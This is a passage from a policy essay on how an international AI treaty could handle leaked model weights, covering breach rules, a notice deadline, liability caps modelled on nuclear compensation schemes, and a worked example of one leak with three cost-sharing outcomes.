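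If one state suspects another of breaking the treaty, Article XI gives the suspected state 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, both counted from when the complaint arrives. According to the drafters' commentary, *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a reply. The drafters chose five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five may be too long.

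Five days is a reasonable time for a government to explain how it supervised a facility, but other states would need a description of a stolen model within a day or two, before anyone had begun to argue about responsibility.

If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining state can take it to the agency's Executive Council and request an inspection. The council has 15 members, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides such cases by majority vote without a veto. If it finds a violation, it may:

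- require more monitoring or further restrictions on AI activities;
- make the state give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend "protective actions".

Article XII of the draft treaty allows a state to take protective actions when it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These actions can include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They are supposed to be a last resort after measures such as sanctions, except in emergencies. The acting state first judges the evidence itself, and the council reviews its decision afterwards.

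Article XII requires protective actions to be necessary and proportionate, but Article XI sets no such limit on the council's other measures. Under a strict rule on leaks, a careful victim of theft could therefore lose its chips. A leaked research model would not normally justify a military strike, because it is not a superintelligence. But under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build one. That presumption would apply to a group that stole a model and started a large training run to improve it. A state that believed the theft was a disguised transfer might treat the licensing government as part of the same project.

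For this reason, the agreement should say that a leak alone is not evidence that the licensing state is building forbidden systems. Forceful measures, if the agreement allows them at all, should target the people training the stolen model.

### What the draft leaves out

The draft treaty does not deal with leaked weights. The word "weights" occurs only in a definition of training, and no article forbids a leak, requires a state to report one or says who is responsible. Several provisions come close:

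- Article I forbids states to "permit" activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, but a state does not normally permit a theft.
- Article VIII forbids states to share banned research. This might cover a deliberate transfer if the model revealed banned methods, but it would not cover every dangerous model.
- Article IX requires secure arrangements for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. It was written for researchers who stumble on forbidden knowledge, not for stolen files.

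A government that lost a model and did not disclose the leak would therefore probably not violate the draft treaty. Another state could still use Article XI, which covers "ambiguous situations", but only if it found out.

The draft could allow something like permitted facilities, because two-thirds of the council can authorise exceptions for safety evaluations. Many hazardous research models would not need an exception, because the draft leaves training runs below 10^22 arithmetic operations unsupervised. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, a short piece of text, so someone could train a leaked model with 70 billion weights further on about 24 billion tokens without telling the agency. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far fewer tokens than that. Running the model would not count as training.

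The agency could also become the source of a leak. Article IV lets it request copies of models from the training runs it supervises, including the finished version. The agency must maintain "robust security practices", but the draft does not specify who would be responsible to other states if somebody stole a model from it. It would be better for agency staff to examine hazardous models inside the permitted facility, so that no second copy exists.

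Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have since revised the draft, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the new version. The revision keeps the 36-hour and five-day deadlines and still has no clause on leaked weights. It replaces the 15-member council with one that initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. Either country could therefore block a finding that it had committed a breach, as well as any inspection meant to establish one. This may be necessary to get both to join, but it would leave the two states most likely to license dangerous models judging their own leaks. A presumption of breach that applied automatically when a state failed to produce its records would be more useful than a vote that the state could veto.

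A finding of breach could matter even without sanctions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the great powers cannot switch off one another's chips and concludes that damage to their reputation would be their main reason to comply. A finding would damage a government's reputation more if other states knew that it meant neglect, concealment or a deliberate transfer. If every theft counted as a breach, they could infer little from the finding about how the government had behaved.

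### A clause on breach

No existing agreement contains the following clause, which would sit beside the clause on notice.

1. A licensing state shall ensure that each permitted facility meets the agreed security standard, undergoes the required inspections, keeps complete access logs and repairs known faults on time. Failure to do so is a breach, whether or not a leak occurs.
2. After a leak, the licensing state shall show from its records that it complied with paragraph 1. If it cannot, or if it refuses access to the records, the treaty body shall presume a breach. A leak that occurs despite compliance is an accident.
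3. No party shall transfer a hazardous research model except to another permitted facility. A party that alleges a prohibited transfer must prove it, but may rely on circumstantial evidence, including missing logs, late notice and failure to investigate.
4. A party may not plead force majeure for an attack of a type that the security standard required the facility to resist.
5. Measures taken in response to a breach shall be proportionate to it. A leak is not in itself evidence that the licensing state is developing a prohibited system, and does not justify the use of force against it.

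## Who pays for the damage

If a leak is an accident, the licensing state owes no reparation, so the agreement needs another way to pay victims such as the hospitals that criminals shut down with the stolen model. The money could come from the licensing state, from the laboratory and its insurers, or from a fund to which many states contribute. The schemes for nuclear accidents combine all three. An AI agreement could borrow much from them, though its claims body would find it much harder to establish what damage a leaked model had caused.

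### How the nuclear schemes divide the bill

There is no cap on the reparation a state owes for breaching an international obligation. In the Chorzów Factory case in the 1920s, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". But victims receive it only once someone has established a breach, and their own government normally has to bring the claim.

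Under nuclear law, the operator, the company that runs the reactor, pays first. American firms hesitated to build reactors in the 1950s because a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover an unlimited risk. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a study of compensation for cross-border AI harm, describes how Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The Act required operators to buy between $50 million and $65 million of private insurance, and the federal government guaranteed more money above that.

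The international conventions of the 1960s have much the same design:

- The operator pays without anyone having to prove that it was at fault.
- Every claim goes to the operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Lawyers call this channelling, and it gives victims a single defendant.
- The operator's liability usually has a limit, and the operator must carry insurance or another guarantee.
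- Public or pooled money may cover damage above the limit.

The table gives the current limits for one accident. The European figures come from Tran, and the Vienna minimum comes from the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006). An SDR is a unit of account based on several major currencies.

| Scheme | Operator's share | Further money |
|---|---|---|
| Paris and Brussels conventions, mainly western Europe | At least €700 million | €500 million from the state where the reactor stands, then €300 million from the member states together |
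| Vienna Convention, as revised in 1997 | At least 300 million SDR, a little over $400 million | The state may put up part of this minimum, and can set a higher one |
| United States | $500 million of insurance | Roughly $15 billion, collected from all reactor operators after an accident |

When an oil tanker causes a spill, the shipowner pays for the damage up to a limit, and an international fund then pays further compensation. Companies that receive oil by sea finance the fund in proportion to how much they receive. Facilities or licensing states could finance a similar fund according to the number of hazardous models they hold. Those with poor inspection results could pay a surcharge, so that careful laboratories would not subsidise careless ones.

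A fund for AI would have few contributors. Twenty facilities paying $1 million a year each would take 25 years to raise $500 million. The American method of collecting most of the money after an accident would avoid that wait, if the contributors were still solvent and willing to pay.

### The 2006 principles

In 2006 the International Law Commission turned these schemes into general advice on hazardous activities. Under Principle 4, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006), each state should ensure that foreign victims can get "prompt and adequate compensation". The state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require insurance or another financial guarantee. In appropriate cases it should also require an industry-wide fund. If these measures are not enough, the state should ensure that more money is available.

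The International Law Commission's principles assume that the state took proper care, and they do not necessarily oblige it to pay. According to the Commission, compensation can be "adequate" without being full, as long as it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate to the damage. An earlier draft in a United Nations document came closer to making states pay, under which their freedom to carry out lawful but risky activities could give rise to liability for compensation.

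The principles are not binding either. The General Assembly only "took note" of them, which completed a project that had been on the Commission's agenda since 1978, according to an account published by the United Nations. They also cover only harm through physical consequences. The same limit probably keeps leaked models out of the Commission's rules on prevention. An AI agreement would need its own version of the principles.

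A compensation scheme for leaked models should copy Principle 6 of the International Law Commission's 2006 principles on the allocation of loss, which calls for foreign victims to have remedies as good as those of local ones and access to the information they need for a claim. A hospital harmed by a leaked model could hardly prove its claim without the laboratory's logs. Principle 6 also allows for quick and cheap international claims procedures, which could spare victims long litigation such as the lawsuit over the tanker *Amoco Cadiz*, which spilled its oil off Brittany in 1978. That case took 13 years.

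Tran doubts that channelling would work for AI in general, because many companies build on one another's models and the last in the chain may be a start-up that cannot pay. This is less of a problem for hazardous research models, since the register would name one facility for each model. If the facility belonged to a ministry, the state would be the operator and would also pay the first share.

A university laboratory might have little money, so its licence should depend on insurance. Pricing the insurance would be hard because insurers have no record of such leaks. If the chance of a full payout were 1% a year, $50 million of cover would cost at least $500,000 annually, and at 5% it would cost at least $2.5 million. The first policies may therefore be very expensive or unavailable, and the state might then have to sell the cover itself.

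### Should a careful state pay?

Public money is the controversial part of such schemes. Tran warns that taxpayers could bear the losses while companies keep the profits, which would also encourage companies to take risks. According to Tran, few scholars want states to underwrite AI compensation fully unless the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. Permitted facilities seem to fall within this exception, because the state licenses them and may commission their research.

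Walton, in *Duties Owed*, argued in 2017 that states should pay for some cyber harm even if no rule forbids the attack that caused it. One example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States attributed to North Korea. The attack destroyed about 3,000 computers and 800 servers but apparently fell short of a use of force. Under Walton's proposal, a state that causes such harm must compensate the victim. It commits a wrong only if it refuses, and the injured state cannot take countermeasures until then.

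Under Walton's proposal, a state would be absolutely liable for attacks attributable to it, but liable for attacks by private hackers on its territory only if it had failed to exercise due diligence. A licensing state that had exercised due diligence would therefore owe nothing when criminals used a stolen model.

The lenient standard makes sense for ordinary hackers, whom a state cannot stop completely without severe restrictions on the internet. It is less convincing for a hazardous model that a laboratory can hold only with a state licence. Walton draws on *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case that made landowners strictly liable for the escape of things likely to cause harm. Hazardous models held under licence fit that description well. However, Walton favours due diligence for activities that benefit society, and safety research is one of them.

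Customary international law is unlikely to settle whether a careful government must pay for the damage. Walton acknowledges that another scholar, Alain Pellet, finds no customary liability of this kind outside environmental harm. States that want a careful government to pay should therefore say so in the agreement.

Governments may also find it easier to pay if no one has to find them at fault. Walton points out that the United States compensated Pacific islanders for its nuclear tests without admitting fault, and that this included $950,000 authorised in 1964 for the people of Rongelap Atoll. But when payments are voluntary, the paying state can decide when and how much to pay, which an agreed scheme would prevent.

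### Tracing the harm to the leaked model

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove fault, but they still have to show that the leak caused their loss. The International Law Commission calls causation a "highly discretionary and unpredictable branch of law". It also notes that courts have gradually relaxed their tests, in some cases asking only whether they can reasonably impute the damage to the activity.

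When police find no copy of the model on the attacker's machine, victims may have to rely on statistics. Suppose hospitals in one country suffered 10 serious attacks a month before a leak and 25 a month after it. No single hospital can prove that its attacker used the leaked model, but together they can show that 15 of the 25 attacks, or 60%, were probably due to the leak. A claims body could then pay each hospital 60% of its loss.

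That estimate assumes nothing else changed. If a new public model came out in the same week, it might explain part of the rise. Investigators could check this by looking at similar attacks that the leaked model didn't help with. If those had risen by 20%, investigators would have expected 12 hospital attacks a month without the leak, and the hospitals' share would fall to 13 out of 25, or 52%. The method would be close to guesswork if there were only a handful of attacks.

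If the licensing state argues that the criminals could have used another model, it should have to name a public one that could have done the same thing at the time. Once the treaty body finds that public models can do what the leaked model can, liability for new attacks should end, so that the parties do not have to repeat the argument in every case. If the attacker might have used either of two leaked models, the victims should be able to collect the full amount from either facility and leave the facilities to divide the cost between them. Many legal systems already have such a rule for harm that nobody can trace to one of several sources.

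Thieves will usually modify a stolen model, for instance by training it further on examples of successful attacks. The International Law Commission quotes a lawyer's description of nuclear channelling, under which liability returns to the operator "no matter how long the chain of causation, nor how novel the intervening factors". An AI agreement should apply this rule to any model made by altering the leaked weights.

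The facility's liability should probably exclude a new model trained only on the leaked model's answers. Such a model might contain none of the original weights, so its origin would be hard to prove. Some victims would go uncompensated, but without this exclusion the facility would be liable for a growing number of models it had never seen.

Many liability treaties excuse the operator if a third party's intentional wrongdoing, such as theft, caused all the damage, which would rule out most claims over a leak. The nuclear conventions, by contrast, excuse operators for war and insurrection but hold them liable after sabotage or terrorism because, as Tran explains, the operator is in the best position to guard the site. The same is true of a laboratory that holds model weights, so it should also remain liable after a theft, but keep the right to sue the thief. A state whose own spies stole the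 model should not be able to claim compensation.

Victims also have to protect themselves. Walton would deny compensation to states that make unreasonably little effort to do so. If a hospital ignored a clear warning for a month, the claims body could pay it less. The claims body should judge a small rural clinic by what that clinic could have done, since many such clinics have no staff who can install an urgent patch.

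### Whether precautions count as damage

The 2006 principles include the cost of "reasonable response measures" in their definition of damage. The revised Vienna Convention also covers preventive measures and any further losses those measures cause. A rule like this would have helped the farmers who could not move healthy animals after the Pirbright escape, and spared Canada an argument over whether a clean-up counted as damage. For a leaked model, it should cover both emergency patching and the operations a hospital cancels while its systems are being patched.

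If the leak notice recommends a defence, the claims body should presume that installing it was reasonable. It should pay only the extra cost of doing so, which is all that Canada claimed for its search for satellite debris.

So many hospitals could claim for precautions that no money is left for those that criminals shut down. If 10,000 hospitals each spent $20,000 on precautions, their claims would total $200 million before any attack took place. The claims body should therefore pay the victims of attacks first and divide what remains among those who took precautions. To save work, each government could present one claim for all its hospitals.

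### Open-ended liability and the case for caps

Governments would be reluctant to promise to pay for whatever anyone might do with a copied file, in any country, for as long as copies exist. The United States and China, as the most likely licensing states, would have the most to lose. Tran also expects the rivalry between them to make it hard to agree on liability. A state facing unlimited claims might stay out of the agreement or hide its leaks.

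Liability regimes usually cap the amount an operator must pay, which lets insurers calculate a premium and finance ministries set a budget. The International Law Commission describes caps as part of a bargain in which victims need not prove fault and the operator's liability is limited in return. It also warns that a cap set too low could become a "licence to pollute", because the operator would save money by being careless and leave the victims to pay.

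Caps can also be far too small for a disaster. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has passed 10 trillion yen, dozens of times the total available under the Paris and Brussels conventions. If attacks with a leaked model cost $2 billion and the scheme held $500 million, victims would get 25 cents for each dollar they lost.

The best compromise is to cap payments for accidents but not reparation for a breach. A government could then limit its own exposure by supervising its laboratories and reporting leaks on time. The facility should lose its cap if it was at fault, as operators do under most liability schemes. The parties should review the amounts regularly.

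### A clause on payment

This clause is also a proposal. It would follow those on notice and breach.

1. A permitted facility is liable, without proof of fault, for damage that a leaked model causes, up to a limit that the parties shall review every two years. It shall carry insurance or other security for that amount. The limit does not protect a facility that was at fault.
2. The licensing state shall pay for damage above the facility's limit, up to a second limit. Licensing states may agree to share this cost.
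3. Damage includes the reasonable extra cost of precautions, but the claims body shall pay the victims of attacks first.
4. Theft, misuse by others or alteration of the weights does not excuse the facility. Liability for new attacks ends when the treaty body finds that public models can do the same.
5. The licensing state owes full reparation, without limit, for damage that its breach caused. The claims body shall deduct this sum before dividing the rest under paragraphs 1 and 2.
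6. The claims body may estimate causation from statistics and make interim payments. No victim may recover the same loss twice.

### One leak with three endings

A private laboratory in state A holds a model without safeguards. On 1 March its staff discover that a copy is missing. Over the next two months, criminals use the model against hospitals and banks in state B. The claims body accepts $80 million of damage, made up of $62 million from attacks on hospitals, $10 million stolen from bank customers and $8 million spent on precautions.

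The example rests on these assumptions:

- The facility's insured limit is $50 million, and it was not at fault.
- State A funds the second tier from its own budget, and the limit of that tier is well above $30 million.
- The claims body has already excluded harm that the leak did not cause.
- The total is $80 million in each variant, without interest or legal costs.

| Variant | Facility's insurer | State tier | Reparation from A | Total |
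|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: standard met, prompt notice | $50 million | $30 million | – | $80 million |
| B: notice 30 days late | $50 million | $5 million | $25 million | $80 million |
| C: official ordered the transfer | – | – | $80 million | $80 million |

In Variant A, the laboratory tells its government on 2 March, and the government notifies the treaty body on 3 March. State A then produces its inspection reports and complete logs, which show that the thief used an unknown flaw. The leak is an accident. The insurer pays the first $50 million and state A pays the other $30 million, although it has broken no obligation.

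In Variant B, officials in state A hold the laboratory's report back until 2 April. The theft is still an accident, because the facility met the security standard, but the late notice is a separate breach. The claims body must calculate how much harm the delay caused. Hospitals need about a week to install the patch, so a notice on 3 March would have protected them from 10 March onward. Attacks through the unpatched flaw cost $31.25 million between then and 9 April, a week after the actual notice. Four-fifths of the hospitals installed the patch within that week. If the same share would have done so in March, and losses were spread evenly among the hospitals, the avoidable damage is 0.8 × $31.25 million, or $25 million.

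State A owes that $25 million as reparation. Of the remaining $55 million, the insurer pays $50 million and the state tier pays $5 million. State A pays $30 million in total, the same as in Variant A, but prompt notice would have reduced the damage to $55 million and state A's payment to $5 million.

The order of the calculation can change how much each party pays. If the total had been $60 million, with $25 million avoidable, state A would owe $25 million and the insurer $35 million. If the insurer had paid first, it would have paid $50 million and state A only $10 million, less than the $25 million in harm caused by state A's delay.

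Sharing the second tier would make the cost of delay more obvious. If five licensing states split it equally, state A would pay $6 million in Variant A and $26 million in Variant B.

In Variant C, an official in state A's defence ministry orders the laboratory to give the model to a friendly hacking group, which carries out the attacks. The order is state A's own conduct, and the transfer is a breach that caused all the damage. Neither limit applies, so state A owes the full $80 million.

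State B might need years to prove that the official gave the order. Until then the case would look like a theft, so the insurer would pay $50 million and state A $30 million, as in Variant A. The victims would therefore not have to wait for proof to get their money. Once the treaty body established that the official gave the order, state A would have to reimburse the insurer, bringing its total payment to $80 million.
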